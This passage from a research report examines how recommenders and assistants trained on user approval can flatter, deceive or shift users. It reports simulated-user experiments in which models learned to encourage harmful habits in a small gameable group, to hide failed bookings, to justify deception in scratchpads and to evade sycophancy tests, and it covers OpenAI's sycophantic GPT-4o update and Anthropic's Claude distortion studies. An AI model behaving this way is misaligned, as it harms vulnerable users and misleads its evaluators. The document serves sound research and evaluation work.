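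Suppose that every article the user sees also strengthens their interest in that kind of article, as in the news simulation. The myopic recommender and the one with the path-specific objective would both keep showing left-wing articles, and the user's interests would narrow. Only the penalty would lower the recommender's score for this, because it applies to a shift whether or not the shift helped to earn clicks. A developer who expects such drift might use a path-specific objective to remove the incentive to influence users and a small penalty to limit the remaining drift. The penalty would no longer have to outweigh what the system could gain from deliberate influence, so errors in its weight would matter less.

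## Testing language models trained on users' approval

Even with a short horizon, a chat assistant trained on its users' ratings can learn to flatter them. Researchers have studied such training with simulated users. OpenAI also trained a version of ChatGPT partly on real users' ratings, released it in April 2025, and withdrew it within days.

### Why users' ratings are easy to game

Developers have usually paid annotators to compare answers to the same question. Users' ratings are simpler, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why developers want to train on these ratings: they are free, they reflect user satisfaction, which companies profit from, and they allow a model to adapt to individual users.

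A paid annotator usually judges a conversation without having taken part in it, so the model may learn flattery that works on annotators in general, but it has no information it could use to tailor a reply to one of them. But a user's own messages help the model predict what that user will approve of. Users may also want reassurance more than accuracy, and they often rate a reply before its bad effects appear.

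To see why this matters, suppose that 2% of a therapy chatbot's users are like Charlie. They approve of 90% of replies that encourage a harmful habit and 30% of replies that question it. Other users approve of 10% and 80%. With these invented numbers, the average approval rates are:

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Questions the habit with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages the habit with everyone | 11.6% |
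| Encourages only users like Charlie | 80.2% |

The chatbot does far better by questioning everyone unless it can tell who will rate it, in which case it does best by encouraging the users it is most likely to harm. The gain is only 1.2 percentage points, so a company could easily mistake it for an ordinary improvement.

This kind of training resembles the final-reward objective, which can reward a system for changing its judge. But in this example the chatbot gains approval by going along with a wish Charlie already has, without changing anyone's preferences. Evidence that a model has learned to win approval therefore doesn't show that it has changed what people want.

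### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with a second language model, which played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, without needing two answers to the same question. They repeated this with the updated model until approval stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest approval, since a company would probably choose that one.

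The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four settings and lasted one or two exchanges.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do | What earned the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it | Supporting an existing desire |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions | Supporting an existing opinion |
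| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed | Hiding the failure |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | Changing what the user decides |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never shown it outside action advice. The researchers were surprised that KTO training produced this behaviour at all, because it relied only on random variation in the model's replies. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

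Only action advice comes close to testing whether a model will change people to gain approval. There, the model influenced a decision that affected later ratings. But Williams and colleagues specified that users who went ahead would have a good experience, and they concede that this setup is unrealistic. The users may also have decided differently because they didn't know the risks, not because their preferences had changed. The experiment couldn't show whether a change would last, since each user existed for only two exchanges.

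The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. So the experiments don't show whether training on approval would teach a model slower kinds of influence that take many steps.

### How the model singled out 2% of users

Some users would probably not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement positively, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated it poorly, and their descriptions implied that they were independent.

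Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group got smaller. It also persisted when these users' profiles didn't describe them as gullible, so the model could evidently use other cues that predicted approval. Developers therefore can't prevent it just by removing such descriptions.

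Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two published sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. These tests use general prompts, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

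A model's written reasoning could also mislead an assessor. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Training had not involved any written reasoning, so the justifications were a by-product of rewarding the replies. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

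### How far the mitigations helped

The researchers first mixed examples from two safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, but scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

The researchers next used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They compared versions of the filter that used a general instruction to identify harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, or rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, one filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by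 questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the filter often missed the harm. GPT-4o-mini did the filtering and also produced most of the study's measurements of behaviour, so it may have missed some of the same harms in both.

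### What simulated users can and cannot show

With simulated users, researchers can train a harmful chatbot without exposing real people to it. Unlike developers whose chatbots serve real people, they know exactly which users are susceptible. They can also change one trait and repeat the experiment. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small susceptible group when ratings reward it.

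The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the study can't show how common such users are in real life. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings in some settings. This seems a modest assumption for people who want their opinions validated. It is less clear that a real chatbot could identify such users as easily as in the study. A simulated user's description lists the relevant traits together, while a real person may reveal them over months. Memory features would reduce that difference by collecting what the person reveals.

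### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

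The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It also says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

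OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't report training a version without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem those ratings caused. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described thumbs ratings as a regular part of training and attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The two accounts leave it unclear how much the company's use of these ratings had changed.

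Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly wrong, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward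 an assistant for making its users easier to satisfy.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the episode shows that a sycophantic model can receive favourable ratings and reach a very large public. In its accounts, OpenAI does not report measuring whether those users' beliefs or preferences changed.

### Distortion in real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read and classify the conversations. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

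- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe case might involve the assistant confirming a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for instance by sending a partner whatever message the assistant writes.

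The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The rates in the table come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it, with two percentages converted to match the form of the other rates.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
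| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The rates also tended to be higher when users were more vulnerable, more emotionally attached to the assistant, more dependent on it, or more inclined to treat it as an authority.

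The classifications are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so always answering "mild" would meet that standard for everything except severe cases. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they missed people who later regretted a decision but didn't tell Claude.

In many of the reality distortion cases, the distortion grew as Claude repeatedly agreed with the user. For example, a user would suggest that other people were spying on them, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a more elaborate theory on that answer. Users mostly sought this confirmation themselves. This feedback loop operates within a conversation and doesn't require retraining.

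### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 user-rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three types of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that rewarded thumbs-up ratings directly might therefore reward the behaviour that creates the risk.

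Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. The rated sample, unlike the December one, included some value judgment cases. But the researchers counted expressions of regret among these signs, so the low ratings partly reflect how they identified the cases. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Collecting feedback later might help with messages that people regret, but it would do little for someone who still holds a false belief.

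The comparison doesn't show that the distortion caused users to approve. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with distortion potential rose during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users, or the users' willingness to discuss personal problems had changed.

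The researchers then tested a preference model, a reward model fitted to comparisons between replies, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This preference model therefore appears less risky than raw thumbs ratings, but it gave little protection.

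Value judgment distortion potential measures whether a user asked for moral verdicts and Claude supplied them, not whether the user's values changed. The user might have ignored the verdicts or already agreed with them. Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't directly confirm harm.

### What developers test now

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use more directly, using about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't, so a test that ends after one reply could miss much of the sycophancy.

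Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for Claude Opus 4.7. To test the result, the company took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. But the conversations were chosen because older models had failed in them, so they might not reveal new weaknesses in Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training examples alone.

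Safety reports for newer models cover related behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on tests of user wellbeing, child safety and bias. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings. It also discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, which is another reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way with users as it does in tests.

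All of these results describe how a model responds. A lower sycophancy rate is worth having, but it doesn't measure whether users' preferences changed. Anthropic similarly notes that the transcripts in its guidance study can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### A test plan

An assessor can improve on these tests by comparing versions of the model and examining the users most likely to reward harmful replies.

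1. Test the model from just before approval training and the finished model on the same prompts, with several replies to each. If possible, also train a version with everything except the users' ratings. Comparing it with the finished model would show what the ratings contributed, which OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could not.

2. Create sets of simulated users who make the same request but differ in susceptibility. One version of Charlie might have supportive friends, another might have nobody else to talk to, and a third might say that he trusts the chatbot more than himself. Some clues should appear only in stored memories or earlier messages. The four risk factors that Sharma and colleagues studied are a good starting point, and their classification prompts are public.

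3. Use situations like those in the training data as well as standard benchmarks. Include longer conversations in which the user objects to a careful answer. If the developer trains with simulated users, repeat the training with different proportions of susceptible users, including none and 2%.

4. Report results for each subgroup. If harmful replies rise from 1% to 50% among 2% of users and stay at 1% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only from 1% to about 2%. A random sample of 300 users would include about six from the susceptible group. Even if all six received good replies, the true rate of harmful replies in that group could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing 300 susceptible users without finding a harmful reply would lower that limit to about 1%.

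5. Score approval separately from honesty and harm. For a booking assistant, compare its claims with the record of what the tool did, and check whether it has started discouraging bookings. Use a different judge from the one that filtered the training data, and have people read some of the conversations, including ones that the judge considered harmless.

6. Decide before testing what increase in harm would block the release, and apply that limit to the worst-affected subgroup. High approval should not override it, since approval is what the model was trained to obtain.

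7. If the model is safe enough for a trial with real people, run a holdout test in which the held-out group uses the version trained without users' ratings. Measure both groups' preferences before they start and again some weeks later. The earlier tests can show that a model has learned to win approval from susceptible users, but this comparison is needed to find out whether training on approval made it change what people want.

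## Measuring preference change in real users

Few published studies of real users make a comparison similar to the one at the end of that test plan. Many measure only clicks, or ask people what they want only on the last day of the experiment. These results can be informative, but they may not show that the system changed users' preferences.

### What a study needs

A convincing study has three features:

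- The researchers assign people to the system at random. If Ruth joined a feed because her views were already hardening, her later views reveal little about the feed.
- They measure preferences separately from use of the product, by asking both groups the same questions, or offering both the same choices, outside the app.
- They follow people up after removing or changing the system. An answer on the last day may reflect a passing mood or a fresh memory. The best follow-up randomly assigns some of the exposed people to stop using the system and others to continue.

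Random assignment and a separate measure are enough to show that a system changed people's answers by the time of the survey, but only a follow-up survey can show how long the change lasts. A shift that fades within a week can still affect what the system learns during that week, but it is unlikely to produce lock-in.

Most of the studies below report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 s.d. moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and an effect of 0.2 s.d. moves them to about the 58th.

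### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some of the earliest experiments examined the predicted ratings that many recommenders display. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence the ratings people then give. In one of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a television show. Before giving their own rating, most of them saw a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set at 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, regardless of the viewer's tastes.

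People's ratings moved towards the prediction. This is an example of anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a number they have just seen. In a further experiment, the effect increased linearly with how much the prediction was distorted. It also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they weren't just copying a number.

These experiments had random assignment but no follow-up, and people rated the show immediately after watching it. A viewer might have given a higher rating without enjoying the show more. In later experiments, described in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that displaying predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the bias but didn't remove it. One cause of the bias was that the prediction and the rating used compatible scales. How much someone likes a show shouldn't depend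 on whether the scales match, so at least part of the effect is probably a change in the rating and not in the preference.

A developer has a problem either way, because the system learns from the rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that these distorted ratings contaminate a recommender's data and make its later recommendations worse. Suppose Maya would give a show three stars, the app predicts four, and each extra star in the prediction adds 0.3 stars to her rating. She gives the show 3.3 stars. The app records an error of 0.7 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. It also learns from an inflated rating.

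### What bots can show about YouTube

The best-known evidence against strong effects comes from an audit of YouTube. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used bots to separate users' choices from the algorithm's influence. Some bots followed a real user's viewing history throughout. Others switched to a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage.

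The bots that relied on recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real users whose histories they started from. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the partisan history within roughly 30 videos, however long that history was, while the homepage changed more gradually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

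This counts against Russell's claim that maximising clicks pushes users towards extremes, at least for YouTube in that period. If the recommender had done this, the bots that followed it should have ended up with more partisan viewing than the real users. The sidebar result is also reassuring, because in the two-rate example an app that relearns quickly leaves less of its initial error in the person's preferences.

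But a bot has no preferences for YouTube to change. The audit shows what YouTube would offer someone with a given history, but not how the person came to have that history. If earlier recommendations had helped make a viewer partisan, her partisan viewing would still count as her own preference. The sidebar may also stop reflecting her old tastes within 30 videos while she still has them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

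An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides the strongest evidence that a recommender can change what people think. In 2023, users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered and hid some of these posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to the chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, all of whom completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. This let the researchers test the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

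Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers measured these views in a survey, so the result doesn't depend on what people clicked.

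Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The same index moved 0.017 s.d. in the conservative direction, and the published p-value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. Seven weeks without the algorithm therefore didn't move this group back by close to 0.12 s.d.

The experiment didn't directly test whether switching the algorithm off undoes what switching it on has done, because the two changes happened to different people. Nobody knows what the long-term users of the algorithmic feed thought before they first used it. The algorithm may have changed their views earlier, and the change may have lasted, or it may never have affected their views. The difference between the two groups remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted them to have similar social and demographic characteristics. But the researchers acknowledge that the groups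 may differ in other ways, such as how much control people like to have over what they see.

In a direct test, researchers would start with people on the chronological feed and switch the algorithm on for a random two-thirds of them. Seven weeks later, they would switch it off again for half of that group, then survey everyone after another seven weeks. By the usual formula, they would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. If half the effect had faded by the follow-up, they would need about 4,400 per group for the same chance of detecting what remained.

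### Influence that stays in the account

The experiment suggests one way an algorithm's effects could last. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were more likely than those who stayed to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

The researchers also looked at what people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen on their chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher on those feeds than on the feeds of people who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This means that someone can switch off an algorithm and still see posts from accounts it led them to follow. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data come from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension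 that recorded their feeds.

An assessor might switch off personalisation to see whether people's preferences drift back. If they don't, the people may have lastingly changed, or their feeds may still be influencing them through accounts they followed while personalisation was on. To tell these apart, the assessor could also restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the users, with their consent.

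The experiment also compares one way of ordering posts with another, so it doesn't measure the effect of using X versus not using it. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that these deeper political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but seven weeks of data can't confirm it.

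### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Assistants can also influence whom people want to talk to when they are upset. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in two conversation experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

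Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared both in people who had originally wanted the AI and in those who had wanted a human.

It would be natural to read this as the AI winning people over. The published group sizes suggest something different. Before the conversation, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group, or 67.7%, had chosen the AI, as had 258 of the 415 in the human group, or 62.2%. The share choosing the AI therefore rose by about two points among people who talked to it and fell by about 17 points among people who talked to a stranger. Most of the gap seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to a human. (The comparison is rough, because the later question concerned a future experience and not the one they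 had just recalled.)

The participants' other answers fit this reading. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to the AI also came to think better of it, including people who had wanted a human, so the conversation did change their beliefs about AI. But every group had a conversation, so the experiments can't show how much an AI conversation by itself changes people's choices.

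The study also suggests that satisfaction scores might not show a shift of this kind. On average, only people who had chosen the AI rated the AI conversation above the human one on all four measures. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as the human conversation for empathy and enjoyment, but higher for satisfaction. They were still more likely to choose an AI afterwards than people who had wanted a human and got one.

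### A month of ChatGPT

People made these choices immediately after the conversation, and the only human they could choose was a stranger. Shi and colleagues therefore also report a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. The researchers asked the 981 people in the analysis to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the month, participants answered one question about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and another about whether they would choose to do so with a human, so the percentages for AI and human can add up to more than 100.

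| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The bottom row alone doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's preferences. Everyone in the experiment used it, and people's willingness to confide in an AI might have risen that month anyway. Comparing the topics is more informative. Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). The odds of choosing a human were 44% lower.

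However, the groups differed before the month began. 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, so dropout and exclusions may have made the groups less alike. Adjusting for people's initial preferences helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

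The same change in a survey answer could reflect new information or a lower regard for human company. The shift in preferences is real in either case. But someone who has never discussed a personal problem with ChatGPT may try it for a month and learn that it is more useful than they thought, without changing their standards for a good listener. That would not be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

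The chat logs suggest that emotional validation may help drive the shift. The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings, the more likely that person was to prefer an AI at the end. Each increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with almost double the odds of that preference (odds ratio 1.98). But the researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of validation, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have invited more of it.

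### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, directly varied how much an assistant agreed with users. In their longest study, 1,364 people in the United States either had no assigned AI or discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with an AI were to have 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

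Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and their inclination to seek it from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 s.d.). People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version (0.20 s.d.).

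The result for advice is hard to interpret because the weekly question asked people about the particular chatbot they were using. People with a more pleasant chatbot may rate it closer to their friends just because it is more pleasant, even if what they want from advice hasn't changed. The researchers could have tested for a change in preferences by letting both groups choose between the same neutral chatbot and a friend.

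Social satisfaction is a better measure here because both groups were judging their contact with other people. The result suggests the AI affected how people experienced human company. The researchers' analysis suggests that comparing people with the AI was a cause. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but for users of the sycophantic one the difference was only 0.13. Still, both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The researchers also preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main one, so the finding is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

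The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't adapt to each user over the three weeks. The study therefore tests whether an assistant's behaviour changes people, but not whether an assistant then learns from the change.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who learned from these choices would favour the sycophantic version, which was associated in the longer study with lower satisfaction with other people.

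Neither of the long experiments with assistants reports what happened after people stopped using them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes other weaknesses of such trials. Participants have to use a chatbot on a schedule, many drop out, and those who remain know that researchers are recording them. They may confide less than they would in private, or talk about their problems more because the study asks them to.

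### From people to a model and back

Each of these studies covers only part of the feedback loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the whole loop in a series of laboratory experiments with 1,401 participants.

In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They were slightly biased towards "more sad". The researchers trained a neural network on these judgments, and the network's bias was stronger than theirs. New participants then made their own judgments, saw the network's answers and could change their minds. Over repeated trials, their initial judgments became more biased too. The bias grew more than it did when people interacted with other people, and participants often underestimated the AI's influence on them.

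This shows that a model can learn a small human bias, amplify it and pass it back to people. But the result concerns judgments rather than values. Whether a group of faces is more happy or more sad has a correct answer, and someone who starts getting it wrong hasn't come to want anything different. The bias also reached different people from those who supplied it. In a recommender, Maya's own altered taste becomes data for the next model, and there may be no correct answer to check it against.

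### Why the findings differ

The table compares the studies of recommenders and assistants with the standard set out above.

| Study | Random assignment | Measure separate from use | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* | Yes | No, people rated the item that came with the prediction | None |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Fixed rules for bots | No human preferences measured | Only for YouTube's recommendations |
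| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | Yes | Yes, a survey | None after switching back |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | Yes | Yes, a survey | Seven weeks, but no record of views before people first used the algorithm |
| Shi and colleagues, five minutes | Yes | Partly, a stated choice | None |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Of topics, not of AI use | Partly, a stated choice | None after use ended |
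| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Yes | Yes for social satisfaction, no for advice | None after use ended |

Some of the apparent conflicts arise because the experiments made different comparisons. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Making the same switch on X had no effect either, but the X experiment also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. The Meta experiment did not test this, though many people took its result as evidence that algorithms have little political influence.

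Other experiments have tested the effect of leaving a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform stop seeing posts from all the accounts they follow there, which may be why leaving has effects that a change of feed doesn't.

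The YouTube audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured what an algorithm would offer, while the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues measured what people believed after using one. X's algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from news organisations, while YouTube's tended to offer more moderate videos than partisan users chose for themselves. Both results can therefore be right, but neither would justify a general claim about recommenders.

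In one study of assistants, people became less willing to choose a human, while in the other they spent no less time with others. Both findings could hold, because a stated choice can change before behaviour does, or without behaviour ever changing. The studies also used different baselines. Shi and colleagues compared personal conversations with non-personal ones. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, and people in both of those groups discussed their personal lives. If talking to any AI about personal matters makes people less inclined to confide in others, Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison would miss most of that effect.

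Duration could explain other differences, but these studies can't show whether it does. The experiments with assistants lasted from five minutes to four weeks, and the one on X lasted seven weeks. In the three-week study, the shift in where people sought advice appeared early and persisted. Nobody has shown whether it would grow over a year, level off or disappear as the novelty faded.

### Which links have been shown in people

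The evidence is strongest for a system's effect on its users. A feed can change people's political opinions within weeks. Conversations with an assistant can change whom people say they would confide in, and an agreeable assistant can lower their satisfaction with human contact. The effects are mostly small, but they are averages, which could hide large changes in a few people.

There is some evidence that people affected by a system then give it different data. Predicted ratings distort the ratings people submit, and X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed. In both cases the data changed, whether or not people's underlying preferences did. For assistants, the closest evidence is that people tend to choose the sycophantic version. Sharma and colleagues also found that people tend to approve of conversations with a higher potential for distortion. Neither finding shows that an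 assistant had first changed what those people wanted.

No one has yet tested in a real product whether retraining a system on users' altered preferences changes those same users' preferences further. Glickman and Sharot come closest, but they studied judgments about faces and other matters rather than preferences. To test this with preferences, a company would have to retrain one copy of a system on data from exposed users and another on data from held-out users, then randomly assign people to the two copies and see whether their preferences diverged.

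None of these studies shows that a deployed system changes people because its objective rewards the change. X's algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift could be a side effect of showing people engaging posts. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training can produce systems that change users because the change is rewarded. To find out whether a real product does this, researchers would need access to its training as well as its users.

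These studies also don't prove that the effects last. The results from X are consistent with a lasting effect, but no study here exposed people to a system, took it away and measured the same people again. The evidence about values is even weaker. The closest measures in the X experiment, party identification and affective polarisation, didn't change significantly, although another experiment on X did change affective polarisation by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down people's feeds. Mitchell and colleagues describe established questionnaires on basic human values that researchers could use to track changes in values. A study would have to give one to people before they started using an assistant and again some months after they stopped.

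## Estimating when the loop entrenches values across a population

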